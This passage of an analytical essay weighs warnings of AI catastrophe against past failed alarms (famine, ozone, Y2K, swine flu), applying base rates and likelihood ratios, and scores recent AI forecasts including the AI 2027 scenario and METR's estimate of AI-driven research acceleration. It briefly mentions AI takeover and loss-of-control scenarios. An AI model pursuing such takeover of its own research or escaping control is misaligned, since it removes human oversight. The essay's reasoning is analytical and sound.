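The case that Brown's warning prevented a disaster is much stronger. In the autumn of 1965 he noticed signs of drought across India. Farmers were running irrigation pumps continuously, and an American official had canceled a duck-hunting trip because the lake was dry. The government estimated that India needed 95 million tons of grain, and the harvest was 77 million. The United States shipped a fifth of its wheat crop to India in about 600 ships. In return, India agreed to guarantee farmers a minimum price, increase fertilizer supplies and spread the Mexican wheats faster. In a recording published by the Miller Center, *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966), Johnson told his agriculture secretary that he would accept no "one-way deal", and he stopped the ships several times when India fell behind on its promises. Brown is describing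 his own success, and Bihar still had a famine. But a gap of 18 million tons was dangerous, and the United States sent the grain because of a specific warning.

### Recognizing a self-defeating forecast

The best way to tell a self-defeating forecast from a false alarm is to check whether people acted because of the warning, whether their action interfered with the cause of the harm, and whether some measurement or comparison shows what would have happened if they hadn't.

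The ozone layer is the clearest case of a warning that led to action and prevented harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. Ozone absorbs radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica that was far worse than anyone had forecast. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it, eliminating almost all production of these gases. Chlorine in the stratosphere has been declining since the late 1990s, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around 2066. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been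 gone by 2065. Evidence beyond the simulation also suggests the treaty worked, since the damage had already begun, the chemistry was known, and the trend changed after the gases were cut.

People still argue about whether the repairs for the year 2000 computer bug were worth the money. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and little went wrong on the day. The bug did cause harm in Sheffield, England, where a hospital laboratory miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the money went on faults that people could have fixed as they appeared. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries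 depended less on computers and used software that American companies had already repaired. Both sides can be partly right, because fixing a power station's control system in advance could be worthwhile even if fixing every office program was not.

China's government similarly claimed that its one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this figure to a study that drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 and 1970 and extended it. This projected 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998, whereas sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits averaged 22.0 by then. The study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970, and officials later raised the number and moved the starting date to 1980. The effect is still in dispute. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) rejected a newer estimate that birth restrictions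 since 1970 had made the population 360 to 520 million smaller. A claim that an action prevented a disaster is also a forecast of what would have happened if nobody had acted, and it can go wrong in the same ways as the original warning.

If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people will probably argue about whether the restrictions prevented one, as they do about the year 2000 bug. They could compare rates of fraud or accidents in countries with strict and lax rules, but a takeover anywhere would affect every country, leaving no comparison group. The strongest evidence would be something like the falling chlorine, for example if testers found that a dangerous behavior in AI systems became rarer after a specific rule took effect.

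### What action on AI would cost

Responses to warnings about AI range from testing rules to calls for a worldwide halt. Since August 2025 the European Union has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the letter did not go far enough, and called on governments to agree on an indefinite worldwide halt, track all sales of specialized AI chips, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

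| Measure | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | Staff time and short delays | Cheap, but a dangerous system might pass the tests |
| Tracking of chips | Paperwork and lost commercial secrecy | Little use alone, but a halt would need it |
| Six-month pause | Benefits arrive half a year late | Six more months to prepare |
| Enforced worldwide halt | Years of lost medicine and growth, and a risk of war | The same costs, but it might prevent extinction |

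Pessimists Archive argues that halting AI would kill people whom AI-assisted drug discovery could have saved. This harm is real, and it can be compared with the risk. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose the AI systems blocked by a halt could have prevented 5 percent of those deaths. A ten-year halt would then lead to about 31 million deaths, or 0.37 percent of the 8.3 billion people alive. If only people now living count, the halt would be worthwhile when it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the entire risk by 2100 at 0.38 percent, so on their estimate the halt would have to remove nearly all of it. On the AI specialists' estimate of 3 percent, removing an eighth of the risk would be enough.

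Many people who worry about extinction think this calculation leaves out the largest loss, which is all future generations. Extinction is also irreversible, while a society that halts AI by mistake can start again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. On that reasoning, almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice.

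Supporters of population control argued similarly. Asoka Mehta, India's planning minister in the 1960s, called population growth an enemy at the gate and said that in such a war "we cannot be choosy, some will get hurt". A 1970 Ford Foundation report considered compulsory sterilization and said the urgency of the problem "may well warrant action along these lines". Suppose an official in 1976 had seen a 10 percent chance of a famine that would kill 200 million people, and had believed mass sterilization would cut the toll by a tenth. The expected saving would have been two million lives, and eight million sterilizations might have seemed a small harm by comparison.

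The official's worst mistake would have been assuming that sterilization could cut the toll by a tenth. It could not have done so in time, and it seems not to have lowered fertility at all. The predicted disaster was so large that it was easy to overlook how little evidence there was for the remedy. The calculation also left out the men's consent and what they and their families would suffer. A halt on AI would not violate anyone's body, which is a large moral difference, but its effectiveness is just as uncertain. If the United States stopped and China did not, the risk might not fall at all, and less careful developers could take the lead.

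Measures can also outlast the reasons for them. China's one-child policy, driven by fear of runaway population growth, lasted until the end of 2015, although fertility had fallen below replacement around 1990. Officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotions or their jobs, so they had little reason to question the policy. An AI halt would need a stated condition for ending it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but it does not say who would decide that the consensus had been reached.

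## How far failed alarms should lower belief in a new one

Many people who oppose restrictions on AI think earlier false alarms settle the matter, so they never weigh the downsides. Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with three quotations. In 1970 Ehrlich forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next decade. In 2018 the climate activist Greta Thunberg warned that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The editors say they would be concerned if they hadn't heard countless such predictions before.

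Of these three forecasts, only Ehrlich's has failed. Thunberg gave five years as a deadline for action, so humanity's survival past 2023 did not test her warning. The decade in Coxon's forecast is not over. The editorial's argument therefore relies on one failed forecast and the impression that there were many more.

### The argument and its premises

In a fuller version of the argument, Pessimists Archive claims that a respected expert confidently forecast a catastrophe, that it did not happen, and that today's warnings about AI are so similar that they will probably fail too. The first two claims are true of Ehrlich, so the argument depends on whether the AI warnings are similar enough to his to make their failure probable.

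The similarities the essay draws are mostly between Ehrlich and Yudkowsky themselves. Both told readers that it was nearly too late, both think of themselves as scientific, and both supposedly have too much reputation at stake to change their minds. The essay adds that evolution has made humans prone to see doom where there is none, and that evil machines have been a theme of science fiction for over a century.

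Ehrlich's forecast failed because harvests rose faster than he thought possible. His gloom and his refusal to admit mistakes did not cause the failure. A human weakness for doom might explain why people believe false warnings, but it would also lead them to believe true ones. The essay's best point does not depend on Ehrlich. Yudkowsky often compares a fight against a superintelligence to playing chess against a computer, and the essay objects that chess is a bounded game that a program can practice millions of times.

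Recht says *The Limits to Growth* put charts and a simulation behind Ehrlich's rough sums, and he thinks AI forecasters use computers in the same way, to make a fear look objective. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, for calculations that turn a political choice into a technical one and exclude everyone without the right expertise. This is a fair complaint about how people use forecasts, but it would apply to a correct forecast too.

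Recht weakens the parallel with population forecasts by claiming that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about AI systems taking over AI research, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they come from conversations with engineers and from executives' speeches. Nobody in 1968 was spending money to bring about a famine. If AI scenarios describe what companies with trillions of dollars intend to build, the progress in them is more likely than an extrapolated curve would suggest. But the companies' plans support only the prediction that machines will become more capable. Recht writes that the companies want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 extinction statement that three of their chief executives signed.

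*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, is the most careful recent version of this argument. He argues that modern societies have been consistently drawn to stories about technology destroying civilization since the First World War. In the 1860s, by contrast, when British intellectuals worried that coal would run out, the public took almost no notice. He sees the same sequence in each later case. Scholars describe something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme, a few of them tell a vivid story in which it happens soon, and activists and journalists repeat the story without its conditions. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the story.

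Landau-Taylor says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and that the appetite for disaster stories is a reason to insist on a complete argument. He does not conclude that the AI story is false. This is a sensible use of the record, though his list of failures includes some untested forecasts. Scientists said that a nuclear war would end civilization, for example, but there has been no nuclear war since to test the claim.

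### What three failures are worth

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a chance from a short record. Suppose somebody has no idea how often alarms come true, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. If s of n past alarms came true, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The British depopulation forecast of the 1930s, the 1960 forecast of an infinite population and the famines forecast for the 1970s make three failures and no successes. From that record, the *rule of succession* gives the next alarm a 1 in 5 chance of being right. That is much higher than critics of AI warnings have in mind. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 98 failures and no successes.

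Most of that 20 percent comes from the starting assumption, though, because the rule gives 50 percent before anyone has looked at a case. Suppose somebody already believes that about one alarm in twenty comes true, and gives that belief as much weight as twenty observed cases. The same three failures should then lower the estimate only from 5 percent to 1 in 23, or 4.3 percent, because three cases add little to what that person already knew.

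Both calculations also assume that the three cases are a random sample of alarms. If 900 of 1,000 alarms were false in one world and only 100 in another, three alarms picked at random would all be false about 73 percent of the time in the first world and 0.1 percent of the time in the second, so three failures would be strong evidence for the first. But someone who looks for three failures will find them in either world, so finding them doesn't help tell which world it is. The population forecasts are famous largely because they failed, so they are closer to a set of failures someone looked for than to a random sample.

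The strongest reply to the argument from failed alarms is that an example only confirms that some alarms are false, which everybody already knew. Anyone can answer with a case where people worried too little, such as tobacco or leaded gasoline. People who worry about AI make the same mistake of arguing from a single example when they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, which nobody should have doubted, but it doesn't show how often they are.

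A fair count would be much better evidence. Suppose a researcher collected 100 alarms without knowing how they had turned out, and then found that 4 had come true. The rule of succession gives the next one a 5 in 102 chance of coming true, or about 5 percent.

That figure is only a starting point, because there is usually evidence about the new case itself. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If testers find a warning sign that would appear in half of the cases where the danger is real and in one-twentieth of those where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the earlier odds of 5 to 97 by 10 gives 50 to 97, which raises the probability to about 34 percent.

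A second finding of the same strength would raise the probability to 84 percent, but only if the two were independent. Two laboratories that ran the same test on the same system would add little more than one. A finding ten times as probable if the danger is imaginary as if it is real would instead cut the 5 percent to about half a percent. A person who starts from a base rate of 5 percent therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19 to reach even odds, but the base rate can't settle whether that evidence exists.

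### Two attempts to count

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two specialists in forecasting methods, searched the literature and asked experts for past situations like the alarm over global warming. According to Green (2011), *The Global Warming Alarm*, they received 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that involved a forecast that human effects on the environment would cause a catastrophe, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. Armstrong presented the results to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The written testimony, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, reports that none of the 26 forecasts was correct. It also reports that governments intervened in 23 cases, never effectively, and did harm in 20.

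The selection criteria are reasonable. Requiring experts' endorsement excludes fears like that of the man who sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole, though physicists had checked and found no danger.

The ratings are much worse, because the 26 supposedly false alarms include asbestos and lung disease, lead in gasoline, second-hand smoke, and the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer. Asbestos still kills many people every year, and lead from car exhausts harmed children's brains. Three other entries, listed under Malthus, Ehrlich and Meadows, are the same alarm about population and famine, so they are not independent failures.

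The two men who chose the cases also rated them, and in their testimony they called the global warming alarm "an anti-scientific political movement". They described the findings as preliminary and had posted short descriptions of only nine of the cases.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked Green and Armstrong's approach and checked the two cases he knew something about. They had rated both forecasts −1, meaning the prediction was in the wrong direction. One forecast was that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes lung cancer. A −1 implies that radon protects people, but the usual estimate is that it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. The other was that electrical wiring causes cancer, which Gelman would have rated 0, for no effect. He also doubted that such limited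 risks belonged in the same class as global warming.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checks 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms against the conclusions of scientific panels, such as those of the World Health Organization. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists every case with its verdict.

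| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weak support for people who raise alarms, because it depends on a narrow definition. They were asking whether cautious governments regulate harmless things, so they counted a case as false only if authorities had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 to 95 percent, that there was no danger. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is clearly false, and it frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. It is not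 among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

The other categories are open to dispute too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues had called highly uncertain risks real on weak grounds, for instance by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. Such loose criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could try.

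How the cases were selected matters even more, because most came from a few publications by people who thought governments overreact. Hansen and colleagues therefore tested the critics' best examples and found many of them poor. We can learn something about the critics from this result, but little about alarms in general, because such a list was unlikely to include undisputed successes or forgotten failures.

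Hansen and Tickner's swine flu case shows that reasoning from a reference class can produce a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new strain of flu that resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and epidemics had occurred in 1946, 1957 and 1968. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some died from side effects, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but that officials should have listened more to dissenters. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

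### Which alarms belong in the class

The alarms over radon, acid rain, the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and mercury in fish are false on one list and real on the other. Adding asbestos and leaded gasoline gives at least seven alarms that Armstrong and colleagues should have rated accurate. The table applies the rule of succession to several classes, then updates on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

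| Reference class | Came true | Chance for the next alarm | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three famous population forecasts | 0 of 3 | 20% | 71% |
| The 26 alarms as Armstrong and colleagues rated them | 0 of 26 | 4% | 27% |
| The same 26 with seven corrected | 7 of 26 | 29% | 80% |
| The imaginary fair sample | 4 of 100 | 5% | 34% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real risks and false alarms | 28 of 32 | 85% | 98% |

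The same evidence about the same new danger gives a probability anywhere from 27 to 98 percent, depending on the base rate. The last row is not credible, because it leaves out the undecided cases and every alarm that no government acted on, and a "real risk" in that table may be a small one. Base rates from health scares are probably too high for claims of AI catastrophe, because people find it much easier to be right about a hazard that raises cancer rates a little, such as radon, than about one that kills a tenth of humanity.

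A class limited to forecasts of mass death would be more relevant, and some of those forecasts came true. For years before 2020, epidemiologists warned that a new respiratory virus would spread around the world. Covid-19 did, and the World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

Other cases are hard to classify. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that bombers would wipe out European civilization in the next war. The war began seven years later, and Palladium puts the deaths at around 7 percent of Europe's population. But this was about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, most of the killing involved bullets and shells, and civilization recovered. As a forecast of mass death, Baldwin's warning was right about the scale and wrong about the means, but as a forecast of the end of civilization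 it was wrong. Forecasts of AI catastrophe raise the same problem, because some people mean extinction and others mean a loss of control that most people would survive.

Forecasts could also be grouped by the forecaster's expertise. Ehrlich studied butterflies and von Foerster was a physicist and engineer, while Hinton and Bengio are warning about a technology they helped to invent, much as chemists warned about CFCs. That is a reason to take the AI warnings more seriously than the population ones. But the adjustment should be modest, because the failed forecasters of the 1930s included demographers, and the people who wrongly expected a swine flu epidemic ran the government's disease center.

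No rule determines which past alarms to compare with a new one. The most useful test of a proposed reference class is whether its members share whatever made the alarms come true or fail. Ehrlich's failed forecast, for instance, is evidence mainly about dangers that people can reduce as quickly and profitably as farmers raised their harvests. Sharing a trait such as being a bestseller, or having an author who appears on television, doesn't make alarms comparable in this way.

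### Alarms that drop out of the record

People compile lists of alarms partly from memory, which is selective. If 20 of 100 alarms came true, a writer might recall 40 of the 80 failures, because they make good stories, but only 2 of the 20 successes. He would then conclude that about 5 percent of alarms come true (2 of 42), when the actual share is 20 percent.

Successful warnings go missing from the record of past alarms for several reasons. A warning that everyone now accepts, like the one about asbestos, stops feeling like an alarm and becomes a safety regulation. When people avert a danger, there is no event to remember. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If American agencies had foiled them, the agencies would have received little credit, because the public would hardly have noticed. Interested parties can also get true alarms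 listed as false. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on the hazards of their products.

But failed alarms are forgotten too. Landau-Taylor mentions several fears that never reached a large public, among them tiny self-copying machines that would consume the planet. Nobody knows how many such alarms there were, and counting them would lower the base rate. We therefore don't know whether the base rate is too high or too low, or by how much. The remedy is to record alarms when people issue them and check all of them later, as Tetlock did with his experts' forecasts.

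The other gap in the record is that it cannot include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Every extinction forecast that anyone can examine has therefore failed, and this would be true even if such forecasts were usually sound.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of an asteroid strike, and a strike kills all of a planet's inhabitants half of the time. About 500 planets escape a strike, and the inhabitants of about 250 others survive one. Only about a third of the surviving civilizations find a strike in their past, though strikes hit half of all the planets.

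Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that estimates are biased because only survivors can examine the record. A comment on the forum post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reaches the same view by comparing the problem to a biased coin. The bias affects how the coin lands, and how it lands decides whether anyone survives to look. Once observers know how the coin landed, their survival tells them nothing more about the bias, so the comment concludes that counting past outcomes is sound. Another post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that this simple method is probably fine, while allowing that its argument might be missing something.

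Suppose each planet's chance of a strike is either 10 percent or 50 percent, half of strikes are fatal, and a civilization finds no strike in its past. By simple counting, a clean record has a probability of 90 percent if strikes are rare and 50 percent if they are common, which favors rare strikes by a factor of 1.8. Someone who thinks survival itself can't count as evidence looks only at planets with survivors, where the probabilities are about 95 and 67 percent and the factor is 1.4. The clean record is reassuring under both methods, but less so under the second. If every strike were fatal, the second method would give no reassurance, while simple counting would still give a factor of 1.8.

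Few of the failed population forecasts can be excused on the grounds that nobody would have survived to record a success. If hundreds of millions of people had died of famine, as Ehrlich forecast, billions would have been left to confirm it. People would also have noticed if Britain had lost nine-tenths of its population, and a war over surplus men would have had survivors. Many claims of AI catastrophe could be confirmed in the same way, since a takeover that left most people alive would be obvious to them.

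The excuse applies only to forecasts that everyone will die, since nobody would survive to record a correct one. It makes the absence of past successes less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the next forecast is true. It also doesn't help a forecaster whose date has passed. If somebody says that humanity will be extinct by 2010, everyone alive in 2011 knows that he was wrong.

### Distrusting a person and distrusting an argument

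According to Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Yudkowsky once made almost exactly that forecast, claiming that nanotechnology, or building machines on the scale of molecules, would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari counts this against the book's warnings but points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

How much a warning should raise the probability of a danger depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of real dangers the forecaster warns about divided by the share of imaginary ones. If a forecaster warns of 90 percent of real dangers and 80 percent of imaginary ones, the ratio is 1.125, and a warning raises a 5 percent probability to about 5.6 percent. If he warns of only 9 percent of imaginary dangers, the ratio is 10, and a warning raises the same probability to about 34 percent. A poor record can make a forecaster's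 warning worthless as evidence, but a worthless warning leaves the probability unchanged and is no reason to think the danger less likely.

The failed forecasts by Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are good reasons to ignore their confidence and look for other evidence for their claims. Hinton and Bengio have no such history of predicting catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's failures don't discredit them. But if they had adopted his argument, their agreement would add less support than their fame suggests, and the argument would have to be judged on its merits.

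A type of argument can have a bad record, just as a forecaster can. Ehrlich's famine forecast and Charles's lowest projection for Britain both continued a trend and assumed that nobody would do anything different. That kind of argument deserves suspicion even when the forecaster using it has never been wrong. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* connects distrust of the forecaster with distrust of the argument. It says that Ehrlich's early failure cannot make him wrong now, but suggests that he is still working from the same false premises.

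Landau-Taylor identifies another pattern, a jump from claiming that a catastrophe is possible in principle to claiming that it will happen soon. He thinks warnings about AI make the same jump, and says people should insist on an argument that covers every step, however many graphs or famous names accompany a partial one. That is good advice about what to believe, but strictly requiring such an argument before acting would have delayed action on real dangers. Molina and Rowland based their warning about CFCs on chemistry and calculations alone, eleven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

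## How forecasts about AI have done so far

Forecasts about asbestos, swine flu and famine are only indirect evidence about AI forecasts. People have also been making dated forecasts about AI itself for about a decade, and enough of the dates have passed to score some of them. Most predict what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year. Far fewer predict the resulting harm, and those need separate scoring because a forecaster can be right about what a system can do and wrong about its effect on people, much as Ehrlich was right about population and wrong about famine.

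### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The superforecasters who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38 percent, and the AI specialists who put it at 3 percent, also made forecasts about the near future in the same tournament. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Four questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

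| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favor the specialists by a factor of about 65 if the results were independent. But the same rapid progress raised all four scores, so together they provide little more evidence than one or two questions would.

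Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the specialists in other fields did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a sixtieth of what the specialists had forecast. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

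The organizers had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose estimates of extinction deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how worried they were about 2100. These data therefore don't support the view that the superforecasters' failure on the Olympiad discredits their 0.38 percent estimate, though 38 questions over three years are a weak test of judgment about a century.

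### Expectations since 2022

Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts alongside those of superforecasters, researchers and company heads.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
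| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contest problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row refers to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he assumed a trend halfway between the old one and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as small, when it is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Company leaders were the only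 group he found too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in spring 2026 with their answers nine months earlier. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

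Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the panel still expected it to be decades away, with a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The report defines it as an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The same people expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human about three and a half hours. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, a new result put that task length at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

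The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how far AI is from the panel's definition. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, had AI agents attempt real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That is still far from outperforming nearly all professionals in every occupation. But the panel's median of 2050, given half a year before this result, is hard to reconcile with such fast progress unless the remaining projects are much harder than those the agents can already do.

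*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates that individual forecasters have given for AGI. The forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026.

Some records also look less one-sided than Todd's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in a survey were close to the results on most benchmarks, although about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the loudest public predictions, and only one of its five settled entries came true. The misses include predictions that by the end of 2025 an AI would be smarter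 than any human and AI would be writing 90 percent of code. The code forecast was wrong about the date, but by May 2026 AI was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. A site that picks the loudest predictions will collect mostly overconfident ones, just as lists of famous population alarms do.

### *AI 2027* and what happened

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed set of dated predictions. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company automates its own research, and it has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge it by its dates. The outcomes reported here come from Todd and from two reviews by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario.

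| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents score 85% on a test of real software repairs | 74.5% |
| Late 2025 | Leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI laboratories into one state-led project | No sign of it |
| Mid-2026 | China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months behind |
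| September 2026 | Leading company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year | Anthropic reached about $65 billion |
| March 2027 | AI codes better than any human | Not yet due |

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable items was about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The group later revised this to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, an event that the scenario placed twelve months after its publication would happen after sixteen. On that basis, the group expected AI to take over human engineers' coding work in mid-2027.

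The scenario's clearest misses were in the response step, which concerns how people would react. The Chinese government did not take over the country's AI industry on schedule. The group considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no rise, though it suspects that it chose the wrong survey. In the trend step, technical progress was somewhat slower than forecast and revenue grew faster.

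The title also caused a problem with the certainty step. Readers could take 2027 as the expected date, but it was only the authors' most likely year. Their median dates were later, because the possible dates extended much further after 2027 than before it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put his median for superhuman coding at 2030. A scenario has to give one date for each event, and people who repeat it tend to drop the range around that date.

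In November 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies a speedup of about 1.8 times from AI alone.

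*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says this puts reality several months ahead of the scenario, although the group that wrote the scenario had graded reality as behind it. In the scenario, the superhuman coder of March 2027 makes the search for better algorithms four times faster. Algorithms account for about half of all progress and computing power for the rest, so overall progress roughly doubles. A doubling in October 2026 would be five months early, which could explain Mowshowitz's view. But Anthropic does not have a superhuman coder, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The group's grades cover many items, including some that lag badly, such as how much AI helped researchers at the start.

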